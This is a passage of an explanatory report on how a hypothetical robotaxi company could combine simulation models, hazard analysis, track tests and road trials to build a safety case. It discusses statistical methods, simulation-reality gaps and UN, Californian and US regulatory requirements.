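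The likely cause, which Popov and colleagues describe in the appendix, is that the model initially ignores large differences in how often each move occurred. For example, a car driving fast through an intersection without braking could move to seven other states. It started braking while still fast and in the intersection in only 2 of 3,111 recorded cases, but this move has the highest listed rate of the seven. If the model selects moves in proportion to those rates, the simulated car starts braking there about a quarter of the time.

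The accident probabilities are therefore unreliable as forecasts, and the ranking of the four braking states may be unreliable too, since both depend on how long the car spends in each state. The invented company could still use the model's structure, adding states for work zones, heavy rain or a failed network, with frequencies measured in its own city. Popov and colleagues expect the method to work with tens of thousands of states, although finding reliable numbers for them all would be hard. They recommend varying the uncertain numbers to see which ones affect the result, which would show the company where better data would help most.

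### Estimating what the trial has not seen

Seven of the 56 possible moves between the eight states never occurred in the recordings. Some are physically impossible, such as a car going straight from braking at low speed to driving fast, but others may just be rare. The Good-Turing method (Good, 1953) estimates the total probability of the moves that are possible but have not yet been recorded.

Suppose a kind of failure occurs at a rate r per mile. The chance that it appears exactly once in n miles is

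rn × e^(−rn).

The chance that it does not appear in those n miles and then turns up in the next mile is about

r × e^(−rn).

The first expression is n times the second. This is true for every kind of failure, whatever its rate, so it is also true of their sum. If N₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n miles, new kinds should therefore appear at a rate of about

N₁/n

per mile. The company does not need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

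If 40 kinds of failure each appeared once in the company's million trial miles, it should expect a new kind about once every 25,000 miles. At 100 miles per car per day, the 50 trial cars would encounter one every five days, and the 1,000 deployed cars about four a day at first. Discoveries would gradually become less frequent as fewer kinds remained to be found, so the company should expect fewer than 40 new kinds in its second million miles.

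The calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that the later miles resemble the trial miles. If three cars make the same mistake at the same closure, an engineer who counts each car will record that kind of failure three times and so exclude it from N₁, even though the cars have met only one such closure. The company should count separate situations instead and, as with the zero-event bound, keep the software the same.

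The result also depends on how engineers sort failures into kinds. Suppose they decide that the 40 single failures are 20 kinds that have each appeared twice. N₁ falls to zero, and the estimate implies that no new kinds remain, although neither the cars nor the city has changed. The company should therefore fix its categories before it looks at the counts. Even then, a zero is weak evidence that no new kinds remain, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles has a 90% chance of not appearing during the trial.

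The estimate also does not distinguish a scraped wheel from a death. A high figure is useful to the company mainly as a warning that its list of failures is far from complete. Even a low figure gives no assurance about conditions that the trial excluded.

### Finding contexts that no data contain

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Montes applied to a flight test, can find hazards in conditions that nobody has recorded. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when no part has broken.

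The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a passenger drowning, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car in deep water. Then they draw a diagram of who controls what. For the robotaxi service, it would show the company restricting where the cars may go, the software steering each car, the remote assistants advising the software, and the police and road crews directing traffic. Arrows show the instructions each gives and the information that comes back.

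Next, the analysts take each instruction and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Way in which control can be unsafe | Example on a flooded street |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives a necessary instruction | The software does not stop the car before deep water |
| Somebody gives a harmful instruction | The software tells the car to pull over into a flooded car park |
| An instruction comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The company closes the street after the car has entered it |
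| An instruction ends too soon or lasts too long | A closure expires while the street is still under water |

Finally, they work out how each case could happen. The company might close a street too late because the flood warning was late, as in Atlanta. The warning might cover the wrong district, or the order might not reach the car. A burst water main might also flood the street on a dry night, and no weather warning would come, however good the forecasts were. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood of this kind, and Waymo did not answer the question.

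The analysts can think of the burst main even if the company's data contains no floods. They only have to notice that the restriction depends on weather and that water can come from other sources. The same questions would help with hand signals. If an officer waves a car forward and then signals it to stop, the analysts would ask what happens if a passing truck hides the second signal.

The method depends on what the people who draw the diagram know. If nobody on the team knows about traffic breaks, the diagram may omit the patrol car, so the team should include, or at least interview, police officers, road crews and school-bus drivers. The analysis can also produce hundreds of cases without showing how likely any of them is.

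For some of these cases, the company can get the frequencies from other organisations. Suppose the water utility's records show 30 pipe bursts a year that each leave a street deeply flooded for half an hour before a crew closes the street. If the cars spread their driving evenly over the city's 1,000 miles of streets, the 50 trial cars would pass a given point about five times a day and meet about two such floods in 200 days. The full fleet would pass it 100 times a day and meet about 60 floods a year.

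## When does a model's result count as evidence?

The water-main figures imply that the invented company's cars will meet about two deep floods in the 200-day trial and about 60 a year in full service. Before relying on the 60, the company has to check three things:

- whether the code computes what its authors intended
- whether the model matches reality where somebody has compared the two
- whether the safety claim lies inside the range of that comparison

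A programmer might enter half an hour as half a day. The program would still run but would predict about 1,500 floods a year. Engineers catch such mistakes by working out a simple case by hand or asking a colleague to write the program again. These checks, called verification, can't show that the formula was the right one to use.

Validation compares the model with reality. If the trial cars meet two floods, as forecast, that only weakly supports the model. Even if the true average were five, the cars would meet two or fewer about one time in eight.

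If the trial ran through a mild spring, it also provides little evidence about a freezing January, when more pipes may burst. The change from 50 cars to 1,000 matters a great deal for standoffs between robotaxis but less for floods, because one car's chance of meeting a flood hardly depends on the other cars.

### The check behind the Michigan simulation

Before testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues checked their simulated human drivers against crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types, and of the road layouts where crashes happened, also closely resembled Ann Arbor's records. This check is useful because a simulation without human mistakes can't be used to test how a car copes with those mistakes.

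However, the researchers had adjusted the drivers' lapses in the simulation until the simulated crashes resembled local records, so some of the agreement shows only that the adjustment worked. Comparing the simulation, without further adjustment, with crash records from a different town would be a harder test.

The researchers had no real data to check how many vehicles were on the simulated roads, how fast they drove or how long they waited at traffic lights. These measures matter because two errors can cancel out in the crash rate. Suppose real drivers have 1,000 conflicts per million miles, meaning situations where somebody has to act to prevent a crash, and they crash in three of them. If the simulated traffic is too thin, it might produce only 500 conflicts, but if the simulated drivers are also twice as likely to crash in each one, they will still crash three times and match the real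 rate. A robotaxi that fails in one conflict in 500 would crash twice per million miles in the city but only once in the simulation.

A simulation could reproduce every human crash statistic and still be wrong about how people react to an automated car, because those statistics describe people driving among other people. Autoware overreacted to most cut-ins, and a driver behind a car like that might follow too closely, overtake in frustration or learn to keep well back.

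Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that a well-calibrated simulated driver may follow human-like paths and still fail to interact properly with the vehicles around it. Their survey assumes that automated vehicles are rare and that people drive the surrounding cars. That may be reasonable for a trial with 50 cars, but it is less reasonable outside a stadium where 100 robotaxis are waiting for passengers.

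The crashes in the Michigan track tests don't show how real drivers would have responded either, because the tests put a real Lincoln in virtual traffic. The invented company can get some of this evidence from its trial by recording how closely people follow its cars, how often they overtake and how much room they leave when they cut in.

### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Differences between simulation and reality can mislead engineers in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls them false confidence, when a real failure doesn't appear in simulation, and false alarms, when a simulated failure doesn't happen in reality.

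*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares a small model car driven around indoor tracks with a simulated copy. One driving system steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar to find obstacles and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

The researchers also tried two mixtures of real and virtual testing. In one, the real car drove around the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, a computer added virtual objects to the real sensor data.

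| Test | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any version. An engineer who compared only those runs would have concluded that the simulation was accurate.

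The samples are small. If the real and simulated cars were equally likely to fail, a split as uneven as the first row's would occur about once in 126 comparisons, the second row's about once in 13 and the third's about once in 10. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts every time, but four failures in eight runs are consistent with any true failure rate from 16% to 84%.

The real-world failures in the second row seem to have come from perception, which the simulation had made too easy. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The Michigan results also call for caution, because Autoware too received the true positions of other road users.

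The steering comparison shows why it matters which conditions a check covers. The simulated car's turning circle was about 14% too tight to the right and 45% too tight to the left. The researchers suspect that somebody calibrated the simulated steering on right turns. If so, the calibration may have been sound, but it didn't cover left turns.

These figures show that the error can go in either direction, even with the same car and simulator. They don't give the size of the gap for a commercial robotaxi, which has better sensors and probably a much better simulator.

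Different simulators can also give different results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found failures that occurred in one simulator but not in another, and recommends repeating at least the final set of failures in a second simulator. This can save engineers from chasing false alarms. But the company shouldn't discard a failure just because the second simulator doesn't reproduce it, since the first may be more realistic. It also shouldn't treat matching results as proof, because both simulators may leave out the same thing.

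Published research covers some parts of the gap much more than others. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Fifty addressed the realism of surrounding traffic, 12 addressed pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and only three addressed communication networks. The invented company therefore has little research to draw on when it checks a model of a failing mobile network. Only 61 of the studies used more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour, and even those don't establish which differences would change a test result from a pass to a fail.

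### Using the trial to test forecasts

The company can measure the gap for its own model by writing down forecasts before the trial. Suppose the model predicts 8 hard-braking events in 100,000 miles, and the cars have 19. If the events are independent and the model is right, the chance of 19 or more is

1 − e^(−8) × (1 + 8 + 8²/2! + … + 8^18/18!) ≈ 0.00065,

or about 1 in 1,500. The company should revise the model before it uses any of the model's figures for rare crashes.

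What the company revises depends on why the cars braked. If other drivers cut in more often than the model assumed, the model's crash figures for cut-ins are probably too low as well. If 12 of the 19 events happened at one junction, where the software mistook a reflection for an obstacle, the events weren't independent and the probability above doesn't apply. The company has still learned that its model lacks a cause of sudden braking, which could lead to rear-end collisions.

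After the revision, the model needs a new test. Engineers can easily adjust it until it produces 19 events, so the first 100,000 miles no longer count as a check. A million-mile trial leaves another 900,000 miles for that test, as long as the engineers record each forecast before they see the results.

They also have to fix what counts as hard braking and how uncertain the forecast is. If the company had predicted an average between 5 and 12 events, 19 would be less surprising, because an average of 12 would produce 19 or more about one time in 27. A vague forecast is harder to contradict, but it gives the model less support when it turns out to be right.

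A short test can miss an error in the forecast. Suppose the company forecasts 8 events in a 100,000-mile test and rejects the forecast only if it sees 14 or more. If the true average is 12, it would keep the wrong forecast about 68% of the time. Over a million miles, the forecast would be 80 and the true average 120, and the company would almost certainly notice the difference.

### From common events to rare ones

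A correct forecast of hard braking supports a forecast of crashes only if the same mechanisms produce both hard braking and crashes. In the earlier cut-in example, the company estimated 2 crashes per 10 million miles by multiplying the rate of dangerous cut-ins, one per 100,000 miles, by the share of them in which the car crashes, 2%.

A million-mile trial should contain about ten dangerous cut-ins, which gives a rough check on the first number. It is a much weaker check on the second, because there is only an 18% chance that at least one of the ten would end in a crash. The company would have to check the 2% another way, for example by staging cut-ins with a dummy car on a closed track.

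Even a shared mechanism can work differently in more severe events. A driver following the robotaxi may cope every time it brakes moderately, but hit it when it brakes as hard as it can. A thousand correct forecasts of moderate braking wouldn't reveal that. They also wouldn't support a forecast of how often a faulty map update stops the fleet, because the two share no mechanism.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

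Testing a forecast can show that a model is wrong, but the company also needs to know whether the model is close enough to be useful. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a measure called Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF). A simulator meets the standard if

Pr(|s − r| < ε) > 1 − α.

Here r is the share of road scenarios that end in failure, estimated from a sample, and s is the corresponding estimate from simulation. A scenario is a short episode such as a merge or a left turn, and a failure can be anything from a near miss to a death. The assessor chooses the tolerance ε and the confidence 1 − α in advance.

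The difference between s and r comes from chance in the road sample, chance in the simulated sample, and bias in the simulator. More data reduce the effects of chance, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

In the paper's worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88. Using a normal distribution, the probability that the true difference is within 2 points is 83%, which is below the required 95%, so the simulator fails.

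The researchers then double the simulated runs to 4,000, see 102 near misses and get a probability of 0.91, which still isn't enough. The probability rises mostly because the simulated rate moves to 2.55%, closer to the road rate. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to about 0.84. At that rate, even unlimited simulated runs would have raised it only to 0.85, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

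Finally, Zhao and colleagues suppose that engineers improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes. The original simulator could also have passed if the company had collected about 2,100 road scenarios and both rates had stayed the same. It would have passed despite missing a third of the near misses, because a tolerance of 2 percentage points is very wide for a rate of 3.4%. They acknowledge that relative error often matters more in real safety cases.

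A pass allows the company to infer less than it may seem. The researchers run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% range of about 2.7% to 3.0%. In the version of the paper accepted for a conference, Zhao and colleagues add the tolerance to both sides of this range and conclude with 90% confidence that the real rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%. But the 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% range of about 2.1% to 4.7%, so in this example the simulated runs add nothing to what the company already knew about the overall rate.

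In another version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues leave out that final range and ask instead for separate evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as the quality of its physical models and of its development. They haven't yet worked out how to combine this evidence with the statistics.

REF needs road scenarios that represent real operation, comparable simulated scenarios and enough failures in both, so it is least helpful for the rarest harms. If the company's trial contains no serious crashes, a simulator in which serious crashes are impossible will match the trial's serious-crash count exactly. Zhao and colleagues warn that testers could certify an inaccurate simulator in this way if the road sample is small.

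Similar rates can also come from different failures. For example, the near misses might involve cyclists on the road but trucks in the simulation. The measure treats overestimates and underestimates of the failure rate alike, although overestimates mostly waste engineers' time and underestimates could lead to deaths. Zhao and colleagues suggest a version that accounts for this difference.

### What the UN rules ask of simulations

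An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote on the UN rules makes part of their requirement for credible virtual tests more specific, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the programs that work with it) and identify its limitations. The amendment was part of the text submitted for adoption, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

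The scope of the invented company's remote-assistance model might be a power cut with up to 1,000 cars and a working mobile network. The model's limitations would include the assumption that stopped cars don't delay the others. An assessor could then see that the model doesn't yet support the claim about emergency vehicles, which depends on those delays.

Listing a limitation doesn't show how accurate the model is within its scope, so the company still needs to compare the model's results with reality. Draft guidance on the UN rules covers frameworks for judging the credibility of simulations, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft was due for further work before a meeting in September 2026.

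Manufacturers must also show that their track and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This makes sense because track tests also use models. For example, a foam dummy stands in for a child, and if it reflects radar differently than a child does, the car may detect one and miss the other.

### What nobody thought to include

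A model leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of, however many miles they simulate. The Transport Systems Catapult's *Regulating and Accelerating Development of Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes "specification bugs", where a car could pass every test and still make poor decisions because its specification was poor and it met conditions nobody had planned for.

The best reply is that engineers only have to imagine the parts of a dangerous situation. The Michigan simulation included roundabouts and imperfect drivers, and it produced a situation that made Autoware freeze at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed another car to take the exact position that caused this. Similarly, a simulation with a closed road, a ban on driverless freeway trips and several robotaxis might have produced the traffic jam at the San Francisco ramp, even if no engineer had thought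 of the three together.

This reply doesn't help when one of the parts is missing. The Michigan simulation covered only sunny and cloudy days, so it couldn't show what Autoware does in a flood, however many laps it ran. Somebody also has to decide that a deadlock counts as a failure.

A field trial can reveal some of these omissions, because the city contains things that nobody put in the model. Forecasts make them easier to notice. If the company had not forecast 8 hard-braking events, it might have accepted the 19 it observed as normal for a busy city. It now has 11 extra events to explain, and the cause may be something its engineers had never considered.

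But an omission from the model may have no effect during the trial. If the model doesn't include pedestrians learning to step out closer to robotaxis, its forecasts may be right for all 200 days, because the pedestrians haven't learned to do so yet. The company can tell from the number of failure kinds seen only once that others have yet to appear, but not what they are.

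## How should trials and models be combined before deployment?

The hypothetical company needs both a model and a trial, because its model can omit a hazard that nobody thought of, and its trial can miss one that the 50 cars never encounter. It should begin with the model. Otherwise, a pedestrian may be hurt on the road by a fault that an overnight simulation would have exposed.

### Five stages

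| Stage | Claim it supports | Evidence needed to proceed | Finding that sends the company back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis and models | The design has a safeguard against every hazard on the analysts' list | No unexplained collisions or deadlocks in the models, and written forecasts for the later stages | A hazard without a safeguard |
| Closed track | The real car behaves as the model predicts, and safety drivers can take over in time | Braking, detection and takeovers within the forecast ranges | The real car fails where the simulated one passed |
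| Supervised road trial | The automation rarely needs rescuing on the streets where it will work | Few takeovers that prevented a crash, and forecasts that hold | A dangerous error that the analysis does not contain |
| Small driverless service | The cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do | Enough miles for the zero-event bound, and assistants who cope with the workload planned for the full fleet | An injury the car should have prevented, or a car in a closed work zone |
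| Growth under fleet limits | The claims still hold when the cars meet each other and share services | A set period at each fleet size, and a model of the next size | A standoff or a queue that the model did not predict |

The company doesn't always have to go back to the beginning. If the car takes 24 metres to stop on the track when the model predicted 20, engineers can correct the braking model and rerun the simulations in which the car stopped with less than 4 metres to spare.

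The hardest decision is when to remove the safety drivers. Suppose the company drives only the 50,000 supervised miles that California requires, and the drivers never have to prevent a crash. The upper bound on the crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 18 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The company would need about 900,000 such miles, or 180 days with all 50 cars, to bring the bound down to the benchmark. If it wants to remove the drivers sooner, most of its confidence has to come from the models and track tests.

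The company can also begin with five driverless cars instead of 50. Even at 60 crashes per million miles, five cars each driving 100 miles a day would together have only about one crash a month, and the company could stop after the first crash.

Expanding the fleet slowly gives the company time to find interaction hazards while they are still rare. In the earlier example, the 50-car trial had a 54% chance of missing the standoffs in narrow streets. If the company then runs 250 cars for 60 days, the cars will meet about 9,300 times, and the chance of seeing no standoff drops to 1%. The company can expect about five standoffs in those two months, while the full fleet would have more than one a day.

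Other hazards give little warning as the fleet grows. Suppose the company hires all 40 of its remote assistants before the fleet grows, and then a power cut occurs. Under the earlier queue model, a car would wait less than a minute for help with a fleet of 250 cars, 13 minutes with 500, and 38 minutes with 1,000. Hardly any queue forms until the fleet reaches about 240 cars, when requests begin to exceed what the assistants can answer. Good results with 250 cars would therefore be misleading unless the company also ran the model for the next fleet size.

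### Testing by scenario or by mile

At every stage, engineers have to choose between scenario-based and mile-based testing. In scenario-based testing, they select situations they expect to be difficult, such as a child running out from behind a van. In mile-based testing, the car drives normally and meets situations as they come. Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods mathematically and find that neither is always better.

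In their simplest model, the car has one fault, which makes it fail in a share q of the situations it meets in ordinary driving. If a test reveals the fault, engineers remove it completely. After t randomly chosen situations, the expected probability of failure is

q(1 − q)^t.

For scenario-based testing, the engineers divide all situations into n types and run t/n tests of each. Suppose the fault appears in only one type, and the car fails in a share d of the tests of that type. The expected probability of failure is then

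q(1 − d)^(t/n).

Scenario-based testing does better than mile-based testing if the affected type makes up much less than 1/n of ordinary driving, because it tests that type more often. It does worse if the type makes up much more than 1/n.

Suppose the invented company can run 1,000 tests and has listed 50 types of situation. The table shows its chance of missing each of two possible faults.

| Fault | 1,000 random situations | 20 tests of each type | Half the tests by each method |
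| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In work zones, which are 0.1% of situations, the car fails 10% of the time | 90% | 12% | 33% |
| When following another car, which is 30% of situations, the car fails 1% of the time | 5% | 82% | 20% |

Splitting the tests is useful because the company doesn't know in advance which fault its cars have. It isn't the best choice for either fault, but it avoids a very high chance of missing one of them.

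Some faults, such as a camera that occasionally freezes, can appear in any type of situation. If the chance of finding such a fault is the same in every type, scenario-based testing is better than ordinary driving at finding it only when the chosen tests trigger it more often.

The number of faults found is a poor way to compare the methods. In the example, the fault in following another car causes 30 times as many failures as the one in work zones, so removing it lowers the overall failure rate more. But if failures in work zones are much more likely to kill someone, the company may still want to find the work-zone fault first.

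The model is simpler than real testing because it assumes that every repair works and adds no new fault, and it counts a simulated test the same as a road test. Zhao and colleagues also point out that covering every scenario on a list does not show how much risk remains. To estimate the remaining risk, the company has to know how often each type of scenario occurs in ordinary driving.

This supports testing with scenarios first, in simulation and on the track, where the company can repeat a rare danger without involving the public. Road testing comes later and can reveal faults in situations the scenarios left out. It also shows how common each type of situation is, so the company can correct the weights in its simulation.

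### The injury rate

Suppose the company prepares a short safety case for its 1,000 cars. Its first claim is that the cars will have fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's human drivers, who have 4 per million miles.

The trial provides the most direct evidence. A million driverless miles without an injury crash give an upper bound of 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, which is low enough. One injury crash would raise the bound to 4.7, and the company would have to extend the trial to about 1.2 million miles without a second injury crash.

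The model covers conditions that were missing from the trial. Suppose these will account for 2% of the full fleet's miles. If the cars have 3.0 injury crashes per million miles in the other 98%, the claim is true as long as their rate in the missing conditions, r, satisfies

0.98 × 3.0 + 0.02r < 4.

This means r has to be below 53 per million miles. A simulation doesn't need to be very precise to be useful here. If it gives a rate of 10, the true rate could be five times as high and the claim would still hold.

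Neither the trial nor the model can show how people will behave after living with robotaxis for two years, and the trial is far too short to provide any evidence about deaths. The company should therefore state in advance what later result would undermine the claim. The full fleet will drive 10 million miles in 100 days, and human drivers would have about 40 injury crashes over that distance. If the cars have 29 or fewer, the claim holds with 95% confidence, but if they have more, the company no longer has enough evidence for it.

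### Conduct in work zones

The second claim is that the cars stay out of closed lanes, and that a car that enters one by mistake stops before reaching anyone. This is a hazard claim, so a low average is not enough to support it.

Suppose the trial cars pass 60 separate work zones correctly. At 95% confidence, they could still enter up to about 5% of work zones. If the city opens 40 work zones a month, that could mean up to about two incursions a month, perhaps by several cars each time. The trial is more useful as a source of real layouts to model, including signs that have fallen over and cones that a lorry has pushed aside.

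Engineers can put each of these layouts into the simulation and vary it thousands of times, for example by removing cones, adding low sun or delaying the map update. In some runs, they should prevent the software from recognising the work zone, to check whether another safeguard stops the car. They can then build the worst layouts on a closed track and see whether the real car does what the simulated one did.

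Even so, the company can't know that its collection of layouts is complete. A crew repairing a burst main at night, for example, may have only a van and four cones. The company can reduce the danger by making its cars slow down near any vehicle with flashing lights, and by giving road crews a telephone number they can call to have a street closed to the whole fleet within minutes. If a car still enters an active work zone, the company should keep its cars away from work zones until it has found and corrected the cause. California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving works in much the same way.

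### Behaviour in a power cut

The third claim is that during a power cut, no stopped robotaxi blocks an emergency vehicle for more than two minutes. The trial may not include a power cut, but it can still provide data for the model. The company can measure how long its assistants take to answer a request, and test the cars on a closed track with traffic lights that are switched off to see how often they ask for help.

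It can also hold a drill in which all 50 cars have to pull over at once. If two of them stop in a traffic lane, then at the same rate about 40 of the full fleet of 1,000 would too. The number would probably be higher, because more cars would be competing for the same parking spaces.

The model then combines these numbers for 1,000 cars. In the earlier queue example, about 760 of them are waiting for an assistant at any moment. A firefighter who needs one of those cars moved can't wait behind the others. According to the California DMV, the state's new rules require companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, so the company needs staff who deal only with those calls.

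Neither a drill nor a model can show which parts of the mobile network will fail in the next power cut, or where police will close streets. Each car must therefore be able to move out of the lane without outside help. Engineers can test this on a track by cutting the car's connection while it crosses a junction.

If the cars can't do this reliably, the company doesn't yet have a case for deploying 1,000 of them. It may have a case for about 200, since 40 assistants can answer requests from that many cars without a long queue, provided the network keeps working. The fleet limit should be based on the weakest of the three claims, even if the evidence on injuries is excellent.

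### What authorities and standards require

The UN adopted its new rules in two legal forms because countries approve vehicles in different ways. [UN Regulation No. 185], which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as adopted in June, is for countries that use type approval, where an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The other form is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can turn into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country is expected to start that process but may decline if it notifies the UN of the reason in writing.

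Both forms require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on this system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A company therefore can't look up in the rules how many miles or simulated scenarios are enough.

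The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and EU law also incorporates UN vehicle regulations into its type-approval system (European Commission, 2025). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help enable deployment in the UK.

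The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets a minimum test mileage and requires the miles to cover the whole intended operational design domain (ODD). The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the ODD. Its safety case must address hardware and software faults, hazards that arise without a fault, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review the safety case.

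US federal law leaves more to manufacturers, which certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards. NHTSA can investigate defects once the vehicles are on the road. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency continued to pursue regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first half of 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 existing standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. NHTSA also wants to simplify and renew its incident-reporting requirements for automated vehicles.

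UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It sets no minimum mileage, and it calls for the developer to keep the case up to date after release.

| Rules or guidance | Trials | Models | In service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN rules | Track and road tests, with no fixed mileage | Simulation, with evidence that it is credible | Monitoring and incident reports |
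| California, light vehicles | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without | Accepted as support for an updated safety case | Reports of mileage, crashes, hard braking, system failures and stopped cars |
| US federal rules | No road trial required before sale | No simulation required before sale | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| UL 4600 | Evidence to suit the safety case | Evidence to suit the safety case | Monitoring and updates to the safety case |
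| US defence guidebook | Repeated tests, including live ones | Extensive use recommended | Testing continues after acceptance |

The 2025 guidebook from the US Department of Defense offers non-binding advice and covers military systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. It is mainly for government test teams that are independent of the developer, whereas regulators of road vehicles mostly review tests that the manufacturer has run.

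It recommends mixing real and simulated equipment, certifying a system for particular tasks, and using runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the system while it operates and can limit what it does. The robotaxi company could use a similar monitor to stop a car that is about to cross a line of cones, regardless of the planning software's output.

### Should modelling be compulsory?

When NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in early 2026, industry and consumer groups disagreed about how far such rules should go. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of autonomous vehicles, supported the draft and its combination of simulation, track and road tests, but objected to much of the detail.

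One objection is the burden on manufacturers. The simulation requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and the draft doesn't say how much testing is sufficient. Manufacturers have to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, which the Alliance fears could create "an infinite test space". The Alliance also argues that engineers would spend time on documents instead of safety, and that small companies would suffer most.

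Another concern is secrecy. A safety case reveals how a company designs and tests its cars, and a reviewer might accidentally disclose this or be influenced by what a competitor has submitted. The Alliance also worries that people suing a manufacturer could use its internal safety analyses against it.

The Alliance also argues that rules about a manufacturer's internal processes don't guarantee any minimum level of safety, because the outcome depends on the judgement of the people involved. It says no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft expects. It prefers document audits and close oversight after deployment to a review that could delay the release of safer cars.

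Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests products, also worries about false assurance but draws the opposite conclusion. It wants an independent assessment of each safety case, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its cars are safe enough. It also wants companies to report the miles their cars drive and whether an incident involved remote assistance. Its comments do not call specifically for more simulation.

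After the death in Tempe, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety assessment before they test on public roads, and that the agency evaluate whether their safeguards are adequate. Compulsory modelling would go further. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a simulation with one such pedestrian could have revealed this without endangering anyone.

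The cost objection is reasonable when a rule requires staff records, but less so when it requires the simulation itself. The Michigan laps took 39 days of computing, while the invented company's trial needs 50 cars for 200 days. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the Michigan researchers found serious faults without needing to know how the software worked. The Alliance itself suggests confidentiality agreements and edited public versions.

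False assurance is the more serious problem, because an inaccurate simulation can make a dangerous car look safe. A regulator could partly address this by requiring companies to submit forecasts before each stage and compare them with the results. This would test the model's output, which the Alliance says assessors should focus on. It would also provide something definite to check for the kind of independent reviewer that Consumer Reports wants.

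The two organisations already agree that the UN's standard of a competent and careful human driver needs objective criteria before anyone can measure whether a car meets it.

### When to reopen the safety case

A safety case applies to a particular fleet, place and version of the software, so the company has to review it when any of these changes. In California, seven kinds of change require a permit modification, according to Inside Global Tech. For these, the DMV requires an updated safety case, backed by road tests or simulation, and another 25,000 test miles for an ordinary light vehicle. Even without a crash, 25,000 miles give an upper bound of 120 crashes per million miles. The test miles would reveal a very bad change, but most of the evidence that a change is safe has to come from the safety case.

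The Alliance doesn't want small changes to the ODD to require full recertification. That is sensible if the company can show which claims a change affects. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 a UN working group still listed thresholds for system updates as remaining work.

**Fleet growth** mainly affects claims about encounters between the fleet's cars and about shared services. The injury record from 50 cars may still be a fair guide to how each car behaves around cyclists, but it provides little evidence about how 1,000 cars would perform when they need the same assistants. The company should rerun its fleet models before each increase and compare their predictions with what happens afterwards.

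**A new area** can change both the hazards and the standard the cars have to meet. By Waymo's benchmarks, a fleet with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. A new city may have different cone layouts, school-bus routines or police signals. Even one added freeway ramp can add a hazard if it gives cars a new way into a closed road.

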